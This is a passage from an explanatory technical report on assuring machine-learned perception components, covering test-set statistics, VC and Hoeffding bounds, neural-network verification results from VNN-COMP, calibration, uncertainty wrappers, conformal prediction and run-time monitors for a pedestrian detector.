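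In both studies, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle. For the ground vehicle, it reduced mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness. Detecting this trade-off required both a plain test and a robustness score.

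The model assumes that the data follow the operational profile, which the paper says may not hold, and that the estimates for different cells are independent, which the paper calls hard to justify. The version for images also ignores the uncertainty in the estimated profile and in each region's error rate. The paper lists learning the profile from sparse data, labelling new inputs automatically and sampling regions efficiently among the open problems. For now, the model is more useful for comparing two versions of a detector than for proving that one misses fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

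### Results for subgroups

To show that its detector meets the limit in each condition and not only on average, the carmaker needs 2,995 encounters for each condition. The set of 1,000 encounters described earlier includes 39 people standing or walking in the rain at dusk. Even if the detector finds them all, the result supports a limit no lower than 7.4% for that group.

Making several claims at once further raises the number of encounters needed. With ten conditions, each tested at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could approach 40%. Patel and Jung divide the permitted error probability by the number of claims. For ten conditions, this allows 0.5% each instead of 5%, which requires about 5,300 encounters per condition, or 53,000 in total.

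The team therefore has to choose only a few subgroups, and choose them before it sees the results. *Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, recommends tests that relate to the system's actual surroundings. For a car, it describes robustness to changes in the weather as more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. The carmaker might choose darkness, rain and wheelchair users, and report results for smaller groups without claiming that each meets the limit.

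### Using a test set again

A team that studies its detector's misses and then retrains can no longer trust the old test set, as in the example of the person with the ladder. Reusing a test set does much less damage if the team learns very little each time. Suppose an independent tester keeps the images secret and says only "pass" or "fail", and the carmaker may submit up to ten versions, stopping at the first that passes. If the chance of wrongly passing any one version is 0.5%, the chance of wrongly passing one of the ten is at most 5%. This requires about 5,300 encounters without a miss, far fewer than ten new sets of 2,995 would contain.

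A calculation based on the number of attempts works because the team can't learn from a "fail" which pedestrian the detector missed. Once the team sees the images, it could in the extreme case make the detector memorise them, and no such calculation would help.

The same caution applies to settings such as the cut-off for uncertain detections. Patel and Jung used 10% of each data set to define the candidate cut-offs, 45% to choose one and 45% to test it. They repeated this with five random divisions of the same frames, but they don't claim that this gives them five times the evidence. Agreement between the five results shows only that the result doesn't depend on how they divided the data.

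### From the test set to new conditions

The lidar experiments also give some idea of how far performance can fall when conditions change. A detection counted as wrong if its box did not sufficiently overlap a car that the annotators had marked. Before discarding uncertain detections, Patel and Jung found these shares of wrong ones:

| Change of condition | Wrong detections before | Wrong detections after |
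|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% | 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% | 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% | 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI, each with its own detector | 35% | 55% |

With a cut-off chosen in clear weather to meet a 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections per frame was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. On these figures, a carmaker that tested only in clear weather would report that it had met the limit.

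These numbers are too specific to predict the size of the drop for another detector or in another condition. The rain results come from 24 recordings, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. The last row compares two separately trained detectors, so it does not measure how one detector performs in a new country. Patel and Jung do, however, cite earlier work in which lidar detectors trained in one country lost accuracy in another. When each recording is counted as a trial, none of the comparisons established that a cut-off had exceeded its limit. The experiments still give good reason to expect a drop and to test for it in each new condition.

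### Component metrics and harm

A component can score well on its own metric while the system becomes more dangerous. In the lidar experiments, some cut-offs still met a limit of 1% wrong detections after a change of condition, but did so by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections. A frame with no remaining detections counted as having no wrong ones, so a detector that reported nothing would have scored perfectly. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

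The area under the ROC curve, another common metric, did not reveal the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty score separates correct from wrong detections. In rain it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections that got through almost doubled.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works in the other direction, starting from the harm and deriving the required value of the metric. The example is a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs as they taxi, and it must miss a sign in no more than two of 10,000 taxi operations. The system receives twelve images of each sign and reports the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If misses in the twelve images are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and the system will still meet this limit. Pai sets the requirement at 10%.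 Checking this with the precision Pai asks for would take 26,393 independent images.

If the network misses a sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. If the network instead misses the same tenth of signs in every image, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit of one in 5,000. A team that recorded only the miss rate per image could not distinguish these two networks, however many images it tested. It could distinguish them by testing whole approaches to a sign, and about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would support the limit at 95% confidence.

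Even a count of whole encounters gives every miss the same weight. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) singles out complete failures to detect an object because the vehicle may not respond at all and collide at full speed. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, the car at least slows down before the impact. Speed also matters because a car at 50 km/h has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 10 km/h. Two detectors that each miss one encounter in 1,000 could therefore cause very different injuries if one misses people in car parks and the other on main roads. A test report that lists the car's speed for every miss, and how late each successful detection came, lets the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle distinguish between the two detectors.

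## Evidence from mathematical proof

A carmaker cannot test every encounter its cars will have with pedestrians, so it has to use statistics to estimate how the cars will behave in untested ones. Engineers have tried to go further with two kinds of mathematical proof. One gives a limit on how much worse a model can perform in use than on its training data. The other shows that a trained network gives an acceptable answer for every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested.

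### A bound from the training data

A detector that misses nobody in its training images may simply have memorised them. Statistical learning theory tries to limit how misleading a good training result can be. EASA prints this bound on the generalisation gap in its concept paper:

G < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N ]

- G is the gap between the model's error rate on the training data and its expected error rate in use.
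- N is the number of training examples.
- d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family of models is from which training picks one.
- δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails because the training data happened to be unusual.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of a family of models is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible set of labels. The toy detector with two measurements separates points in a plane with a straight line. It can divide three points in all eight possible ways if they don't lie on one line, but it can't divide any four points in all sixteen, so d = 3. A family with d = 1,000,000 could perfectly fit some set of a million images even if the labels were random. A perfect training result on a million images is therefore weak evidence that a model from that family has learned anything.

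With δ at 5%, the formula gives:

| VC dimension | Training examples | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the toy detector) | 10,000 | 0.054 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 100 million | 0.23 |
| 1 million | 17 trillion | 0.001 |

If the detector in the second row misses nobody in training, the bound guarantees only that it will miss fewer than 83% of people in use. The error limit is 0.1%, and even the toy detector would need about 55 million training examples to bring its gap down to that.

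The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every model in the family and every possible source of data, including sources whose labels are meaningless. It depends almost entirely on the ratio of N to d. Compressing a network to a hundredth of its complexity therefore helps as much as collecting a hundred times more data, and EASA mentions compression as a way to get stronger bounds. The improved bound would apply only to the compressed network, so the carmaker would have to install that version.

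Test data give a much tighter bound. If n test examples are independent and the developers have not used them, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

G < √[ ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n) ],

where G is now the amount by which the error in use exceeds the error on the test. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is about 0.012. Complexity has dropped out of the formula because the network was already fixed when it met these examples and can't have been fitted to them. Ten thousand test examples thus achieve more than 100 million training examples do in the table.

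A margin of 0.012 is still twelve times the error limit, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.5 million test examples. The exact binomial bound needs only 2,995 encounters without a miss because it accounts for how rare misses are. Hoeffding's inequality needs more because it also allows for error rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

Bounds from training data are often too loose for neural networks, so EASA accepts bounds from test data for now and leaves open the use of tighter bounds from training data later. It also wants the applicant to check the bound against the test set, but with a bound of 0.83, nearly any detector would pass this check.

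The MLEAP researchers tried several bounds, first on miniature models with small data sets and then on their aviation examples. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds were precise enough for networks of moderate size to add confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would persist, but were inconclusive for deep networks. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so results for one kind of network did not reliably predict results for another.

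Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on norms, which summarise the size of a network's weights, correlate negatively with generalisation. A network with a better value on such a measure may therefore do worse on new data. They recommend supplementing any bound with hypothesis tests, simulation and conformal prediction, a method of attaching error margins to individual outputs.

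Both formulas assume that the examples and the inputs the component receives in use come from the same source. If all the images are from one dry summer, even a gap of zero would hold only for dry summers. For the pedestrian detector, a bound from training data would add almost nothing to a good test report.

### Robustness around one image

Formal verification takes a finished network and proves something about its answers to every input in a stated set. The most common property is local robustness. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly, allows every pixel to change by up to a small amount ε, and requires the answer to stay the same:

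if |xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x) = f(x⁰),

where x⁰ is the original image, x the altered one, i runs over the pixel values and f is the network's answer. An ε of 1/255 is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Testing can't establish this because there are too many possible images to try. A colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values. If each value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has 3,871 digits.

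A proof for the toy detector takes one line. Its score was 0.83x₁ − 0.46x₂ − 0.20, and the image at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.8 scored 0.013. If each measurement can change by ε in either direction, the lowest possible score is

0.013 − (0.83 + 0.46)ε,

which stays above zero as long as ε is less than about 0.01. The line covers infinitely many inputs. It works because the score is a plain weighted sum, and most networks contain something else as well.

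### Solvers and ranges

Many networks pass the result of each weighted sum through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with one input x, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two ReLUs:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), score = 1.5 − a − b.

Suppose that engineers want to prove that the score is always above zero.

A constraint solver looks for a counterexample, here a value of x that makes the score zero or less. Linear programming handles weighted sums easily, but each ReLU adds two cases to check, one where its input is positive and passes through unchanged and one where its output is zero. If x is positive, then a = x and b = 0, and the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, the same holds with a and b exchanged. If x is zero, the score is 1.5. None of the cases contains a counterexample, so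 the property is true.

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the limit on solvers' scalability. Katz, Barrett and colleagues reduced the problem in *Reluplex* (2017) by postponing the case distinctions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method extends the simplex algorithm, a standard linear programming technique. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that the solver can often ignore many ReLUs altogether. Reluplex is also sound and complete, which means that it never proves a false property and, with enough time, decides every property it is given.

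Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with ranges. In the tiny network, x lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and the score can't be lower than 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is quick to calculate, but it doesn't prove the property, because the ranges allow a and b to both be 1, which never happens. A failed proof of this kind therefore doesn't mean the network violates the property.

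Shapes more elaborate than ranges can represent some relations between a and b, but they require more computation. Galibert and colleagues describe this trade-off between precision and scale as inherent to the method. The best current tools combine the two approaches by calculating ranges, then splitting the problem and recalculating where the ranges are too wide. Splitting x at zero gives a score between 0.5 and 1.5 in both halves, and the proof succeeds.

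### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had trained the networks to imitate the system's lookup tables, which take up far more memory. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and each of its five outputs scores one piece of advice, such as a turn to the left. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues report that these networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse.

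One of the ten properties is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. This is much closer to a safety requirement than local robustness, because it covers a whole class of situations and rules out a particular dangerous answer. Engineers could write it down because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. Galibert and colleagues found that, for most networks, current methods can verify only local properties.

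Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 in less than two minutes per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

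A quarter of the checks revealed a real violation. The team could retrain the model, as Ashmore and colleagues recommend when a property fails, but retraining changes the weights, so the team would have to repeat every earlier proof.

Engineers have also proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that keeps part of the lookup tables. They divide the inputs into small boxes and try to prove, for each box, that the network gives only advice that the tables allow there. In flight, the system uses the network in boxes where the proof succeeded and the tables everywhere else, so a failed proof increases the memory needed but does not make the system less safe. If the proof succeeded in 97% of equally large boxes, the drone would have to carry only about 3% of the tables.

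The carmaker can't copy this design because it has no table of correct answers for street scenes. If a proof fails for some set of images, the car has no more reliable fallback, except perhaps driving more slowly.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The competition that settled the ACAS Xu checks runs every year and gives all participants hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between networks:

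| Networks | Input values | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | Rules for the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 150,528 | Same answer after changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two vision transformers | 3,072 | Same answer after changes of one brightness step | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Simplified YOLO, an object detector | 8,112 | At least one box still marks the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
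| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,288 | Same answer after changes of 1 to 15 units | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million, and the winner proved every property it was given. The transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have only about 70,000 each, but their calculations are harder to bound than ReLUs, and more than a third of the checks remained undecided. Difficulty also depends on the size of the permitted disturbance and the training method. The organisers had removed the easy checks from several benchmarks, so the shares proved don't show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images.

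The YOLO network is the one most similar to the pedestrian detector. It searches an image for objects and draws boxes around them, and the property rules out a complete miss but doesn't limit false alarms. However, its designers replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network to make it easier to verify. Its input images are also only 52 pixels wide, so a pedestrian 50 metres away would hardly show up.

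Two of the three traffic-sign classifiers recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly, but the tools found a counterexample in most of the checks and proved robustness in none. A good score on ordinary test images evidently doesn't imply robustness against chosen disturbances.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are more likely to succeed, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include figures for six networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, one network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool could also prove that the answer would stay the same under any change of up to two brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the best networks classified about 57% correctly and had proofs for about 35%. The tool left 6.6% of the images undecided for the first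 network, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

These percentages come from 10,000 test images, each with its own proof. A photograph of a new pedestrian differs from all of them by far more than two steps, so the proofs don't cover it. To estimate how often a proof would succeed for new images, the team has to use a sample that is as independent and representative as any other test requires.

### What the property leaves out

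A robust answer can still be wrong. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would be perfectly robust, and one that misses a person in a dark coat may still miss them after every small disturbance to the image. The proof is useful only for images where the detector's original answer is known to be correct, and knowing that depends on the labels.

The permitted disturbances may also be unlike anything that happens on a road. One set of 100 properties in the competition concerns cameras that move slightly indoors. The networks must give the same answer when the camera moves by, for example, 0.01 mm or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of them. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.01 mm in less than a millionth of a second, and 1.4 metres between frames if the camera takes ten a second.

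Changes in light are also too large to cover by raising ε. If dusk halves the brightness of a scene, a pixel may fall from 200 to 100. If the carmaker set ε to 100 steps, every pixel could change separately by up to that amount, and some of the resulting images would be an even grey with no visible person in them. No detector could give the right answer for every image in that range.

A better approach describes the disturbance with a few numbers, such as one for brightness, and proves the property for a range of those numbers. The competition includes an example with handwritten digits. A second network generates slanted versions of each digit, and the tools check whether the classifier still recognises everything the generator can produce within a certain range. The tools proved 64 of these properties and refuted eight. Ladner and colleagues report the proposers' remark that researchers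 have studied such realistic changes less than small changes to pixels. For the proof to apply to real handwriting, someone also has to show that the generator produces the slants that occur there. For a generator of dusk or rain, this would be the same problem that the carmaker has with its simulator.

Other properties come directly from engineering knowledge. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some checks test whether the prediction changes in the right direction when the measurements change, and others test whether it stays within an expected range. Several tools settled all 62 checks. An engineer can say how a worn bearing should affect the prediction, but there are few comparable rules for the pixels of a street scene.

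A refuted property, for its part, may matter less than it seems to. Suppose a detector adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by ε in the most harmful direction, the score changes by

10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε.

If each pixel instead goes up or down by ε at random, the typical change is

√10,000 × 0.01 × ε = ε.

The worst-case perturbation has a hundred times the effect of ordinary noise of the same size, so a solver may find a counterexample that sensor noise would practically never produce. Such a counterexample is serious if the claim in the assurance case is that the detector resists deliberate attacks, but minor if the claim is only that it tolerates camera noise. EASA suggests using solvers to find such inputs and adding them to the training data. It considers formal methods a promising source of evidence for robustness, but limited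 for now to local checks.

### Checking the proof itself

A proof applies to one set of weights and, strictly speaking, to one way of calculating with them. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to deal with rounding when they judged counterexamples. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input range, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow this, but the organisers acknowledge that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid may still depend on the software and processor that run the network. Some tools account for rounding, but the carmaker should still verify the converted network and not only the laboratory version.

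The tools themselves have faults. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. Another tool had 955, many because a late programming error spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. In the transformer checks, the tool ACT reported a proof in all 200 cases, while no other tool did so in more than 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the designers of these checks had removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. Another participant, SobolBox, searches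 for violations by sampling and may report that a property holds if it finds none, which its developers state is not a sound proof. A reviewer who sees "verified" in an assurance case should therefore ask which tool produced the result and by what method.

Researchers are working on solvers that write out their reasoning in a form that a simpler program can check, and the organisers hope to require this eventually. For now, the carmaker could repeat each proof with a second tool, chosen with some care because tools from different teams may share code. SuperSimple, which one of the teams wrote as a deliberately basic comparison, calculates its ranges with the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a fault in that library could lead both tools to the same false proof.

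## Evidence about the uncertainty of single outputs

A test report or a proof describes how the detector behaves over many images, but the car has to act on the one it has just taken. An image taken at dusk might have a 3% chance of showing a crouching person rather than a sack of rubbish. Such images may be too rare to affect the average miss rate. The car drives on if the detector outputs only "sack", but it can slow down if the output includes the 3% chance of a person.

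### Calibration

Most networks attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, usually called its confidence. Nothing forces this number to equal the chance that the answer is right. When it does, the network is calibrated: of all outputs with a confidence of 90%, 90% are right. In symbols,

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 outputs:

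| Confidence | Outputs | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 97% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 150 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 50 | 50% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.036. The first bin matters most, because the car would act on those outputs immediately. It has the smallest gap, yet its outputs are wrong three times as often as their confidence implies. A small ECE is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is within a limit of 0.1%.

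Good calibration alone isn't enough. A detector that is right 97% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 97% is perfectly calibrated, but the car can't use that confidence to tell a doubtful image from a clear one. Engineers also measure calibration against the labels, so it can't reveal gaps in the specification any more than a test result can.

### How calibration changes with conditions

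*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares the calibration of object detectors for driving in different conditions. The ECE of Faster R-CNN, a common detector, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector was already badly miscalibrated in clear weather, with an ECE of 0.44, which rose to 0.58 at night. Lightweight detectors that find and classify objects in a single pass were more consistent. According to the review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), miscalibration can also vary with an object's type, size and position in the image, and is difficult to correct without labels from the new conditions.

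The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and choose the constant that makes the probabilities best match the outcomes on held-out data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tests this and other corrections on six image classifiers. The tests used ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and versions of it with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity.

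Three older networks became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. Three newer ones started out underconfident, and their calibration improved because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on clean photographs. It increased the ECE of another, EVA, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe corruption levels, presumably because it had removed the initial underconfidence.

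The newer networks' advantage also depended on the task. When Hekler and colleagues adapted two of them to photographs of skin, calibration again got worse as the error rate rose. A carmaker therefore can't rely on a network's reputation for good calibration and has to measure calibration in each condition its claim covers.

Improving a detector's confidence values does not make it better at detecting objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence values, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Calibration can also get worse even where accuracy partly holds up, as in earlier work cited by *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026).

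### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates its chance of error from the conditions in which it is working. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe how to build one:

1. Engineers list measurable conditions that could affect the output, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.
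2. They train a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about these conditions, to sort inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. They count the errors in each group on separate calibration data, and calculate an upper bound on the group's error rate.
4. In use, the wrapper finds the group that an input belongs to and outputs that group's bound.

A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the network is outside its intended scope, for instance from the car's position. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) calls an estimate dependable if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. The carmaker calculates the same kind of bound from a test set, and both need the same amount of data. Groß and colleagues used at least 200 inputs per group and a confidence level of 99.9%. At that level, 200 error-free inputs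 support a bound of only 3.4%, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 6,900 error-free inputs.

The method was tested on a network that reads German traffic signs. The test images were recordings with added rain, darkness, dirty lenses and other defects, in combinations based on German weather records. The network misread 7.9% of single images. Taking a majority vote over all images of a sign seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average. For 65.9% of cases, the wrapper gave an upper bound of 0.72% on the error rate after voting. If that bound holds, the error rate in the remaining cases must be at least 15%, which would mean that the wrapper separated good conditions from bad ones effectively.

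The figure of 0.72% is less secure. Groß and colleagues drew the calibration data from only 392 recorded approaches to a sign, reusing each with 28 different sets of defects. Even with no errors, 392 independent trials could not support a bound below 1.7% at this confidence level. The calculation must therefore have counted several images of the same sign as separate trials, the same mistake as treating 3,000 frames of 30 pedestrians as 3,000 independent trials.

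Groß and colleagues did deal with this dependence when they combined uncertainty estimates over time. Multiplying the estimates for successive frames, as if their errors were independent, made the result badly overconfident. Taking the highest estimate was too cautious. The best method gave the decision tree extra information, such as how many earlier answers agreed with the current vote, and its estimates were not overconfident on the test data.

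A wrapper can use only the conditions that somebody listed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the list for a self-parking car by working backwards from a collision with a pedestrian to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, light and speed. A Bayesian network then models how these conditions affect the chance of failure and uses current measurements to estimate safety and its uncertainty.

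They also use decision trees to learn from simulations which conditions are safe. Some of the resulting rules look wrong. If fog is measured as visibility in metres, as in their list of conditions, one pair of rules classifies fast driving in very heavy rain as safe when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and unsafe when visibility is higher. An engineer can at least read such a rule and question it, which is harder with the weights of a neural network.

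### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this procedure for a classifier:

1. Collect n labelled examples that the developers have not used in training.
2. Give each example a score of one minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, so that a high score means a bad mistake.
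3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 examples and 95% coverage, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible places among theirs, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold.

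If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. When the network rates an image as 70% sack and 30% person, the set contains both, and the car should slow down. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but its sets will often be useless because they contain every possible answer.

The 95% is an average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of a population. If the sets always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, coverage is 90%. Similarly, if 5% of encounters happen at dusk, a detector with 95% coverage could be wrong about every pedestrian at dusk. In general, no method can guarantee that coverage for every individual input. The carmaker could calculate a separate threshold for each condition, but each condition would need its own examples.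 The 39 people standing or walking in the rain at dusk are too few to support coverage above 97.5%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, as Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. A carmaker has only one calibration set, so its actual coverage may be lower than the stated figure. If it wants 99.9% coverage from 999 examples, the threshold is the largest score, and there is a 5% chance that the actual coverage is below 99.7%. That leaves 0.3% uncovered, the same figure that the carmaker got from testing 1,000 encounters without a miss. To be 95% confident of 99.9% coverage, it again needs 2,995 examples. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose replacing the average with a guarantee of this kind, which applies to the specific predictor the engineers have built.

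The guarantee also depends on new inputs resembling the calibration data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that coverage may fail when the distribution changes, unless engineers extend the method. For example, a threshold calibrated on data from one dry summer may not give the guaranteed coverage in November.

Finally, the answers on which the car will act can be less accurate than the coverage rate. Suppose a detector with 95% coverage returns both "person" and "no person" for half of all images, and only one of the two for the other half. Those two-answer sets always contain the correct answer, so all the errors are in the other half, where one answer in ten is wrong.

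### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detectors raise an alarm when an input looks too different from the training data, for example when a car trained on summer images encounters snow. Such a detector can raise false alarms on familiar inputs or miss unfamiliar ones. Kläs and colleagues argue that engineers can measure the false alarms but can't measure the misses in absolute terms. A carmaker can collect a representative sample of city streets by day, but nobody has a representative sample of everything else. Researchers can compare two detectors on the same collection of strange images, but a detector's miss rate on that collection may differ from its miss rate on the road.

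False alarms alone can be a serious problem. At ten images a second, an alarm on 1% of familiar images would mean 360 alarms an hour. An image can also look familiar when the answer is wrong. A scooter rider on an ordinary street changes only a small part of the image, and the person in the dark coat may resemble many people in the training set.

Kläs and colleagues therefore recommend these detectors as a last line of defence, but doubt that they should get credit in a quantitative argument. They make an exception for simple checks with a known effect. In their stop-sign example, half of the uses outside the intended scope happen because the car has left Germany. If satellite positioning detects this in 99% of cases, the developers can count 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses as detected.

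### What happens to refused outputs

A run-time monitor uses estimates like these to decide whether the car may rely on an output. If doubt is too high, the car refuses the output and does something else, such as slowing down or handing over to the driver. Suppose that the carmaker's wrapper sorts encounters into four groups:

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Bound on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 0.04% |
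| Rainy daylight | 12% | 0.15% |
| Dry dusk | 6% | 0.5% |
| Rainy dusk | 2% | 3% |

The bound over all encounters is 0.14%, above the 0.1% limit. If the car rejects outputs on rainy evenings, the bound for the 98% it accepts falls to 0.082%. The supporting claim in the assurance case then covers only accepted outputs, and the detector seems to meet its limit.

But the pedestrians are still there on rainy evenings. If a is the share of encounters that the monitor accepts, e the miss rate among them, and f the share of refused encounters in which the fallback fails, the top claim requires

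a × e + (1 − a) × f ≤ 0.1%.

This gives the carmaker the following options:

| The monitor accepts | Encounters refused | Misses among accepted | Highest permitted failure rate of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0% | 0.14% | Over the limit |
| Everything except rainy dusk | 2% | 0.082% | 1% |
| Daylight only | 8% | 0.054% | 0.63% |
| Dry daylight only | 20% | 0.04% | 0.34% |

Refusing more outputs makes the detector appear more reliable, but the fallback then has to be more reliable because it protects more people. In the second row, the fallback must work in 99% of refused encounters. A warning to the driver is unlikely to achieve that, since by definition the driver has not reacted in an encounter. Driving more slowly whenever it is dusk and raining is more promising, because the car needs less distance to stop.

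The choice also depends on what the carmaker has promised. If the detector must meet the limit in each condition, only dry daylight qualifies, and the car has to refuse a fifth of encounters. Refusal also has risks. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor that intervenes too readily can cause unsafe behaviour in the wider system. If the car keeps slowing down for no visible reason, the driver may switch the system off.

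### Evidence for the monitor

The assurance case now needs evidence that the monitor works. Kläs and colleagues show how to include this evidence for the stop-sign detector. The detector fails on about 200 of 100,000 test images, and the monitor flags 85 of those failures, or 42.5%. At 99.99% confidence, the lower bound on that share is only 30%. If the monitor is assumed to catch 30% of failures, the permitted failure rate in testing rises from 0.15% to 0.21%. The check on the car's position raises it to 0.25%.

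A good detector provides little evidence about how well its monitor catches misses, because it makes so few. If the carmaker's detector misses five of 10,000 encounters and the monitor catches four of the five, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence only that the monitor catches at least 34% of misses. The carmaker can produce more misses by testing in difficult conditions, but it then has to argue that the monitor catches ordinary misses equally well.

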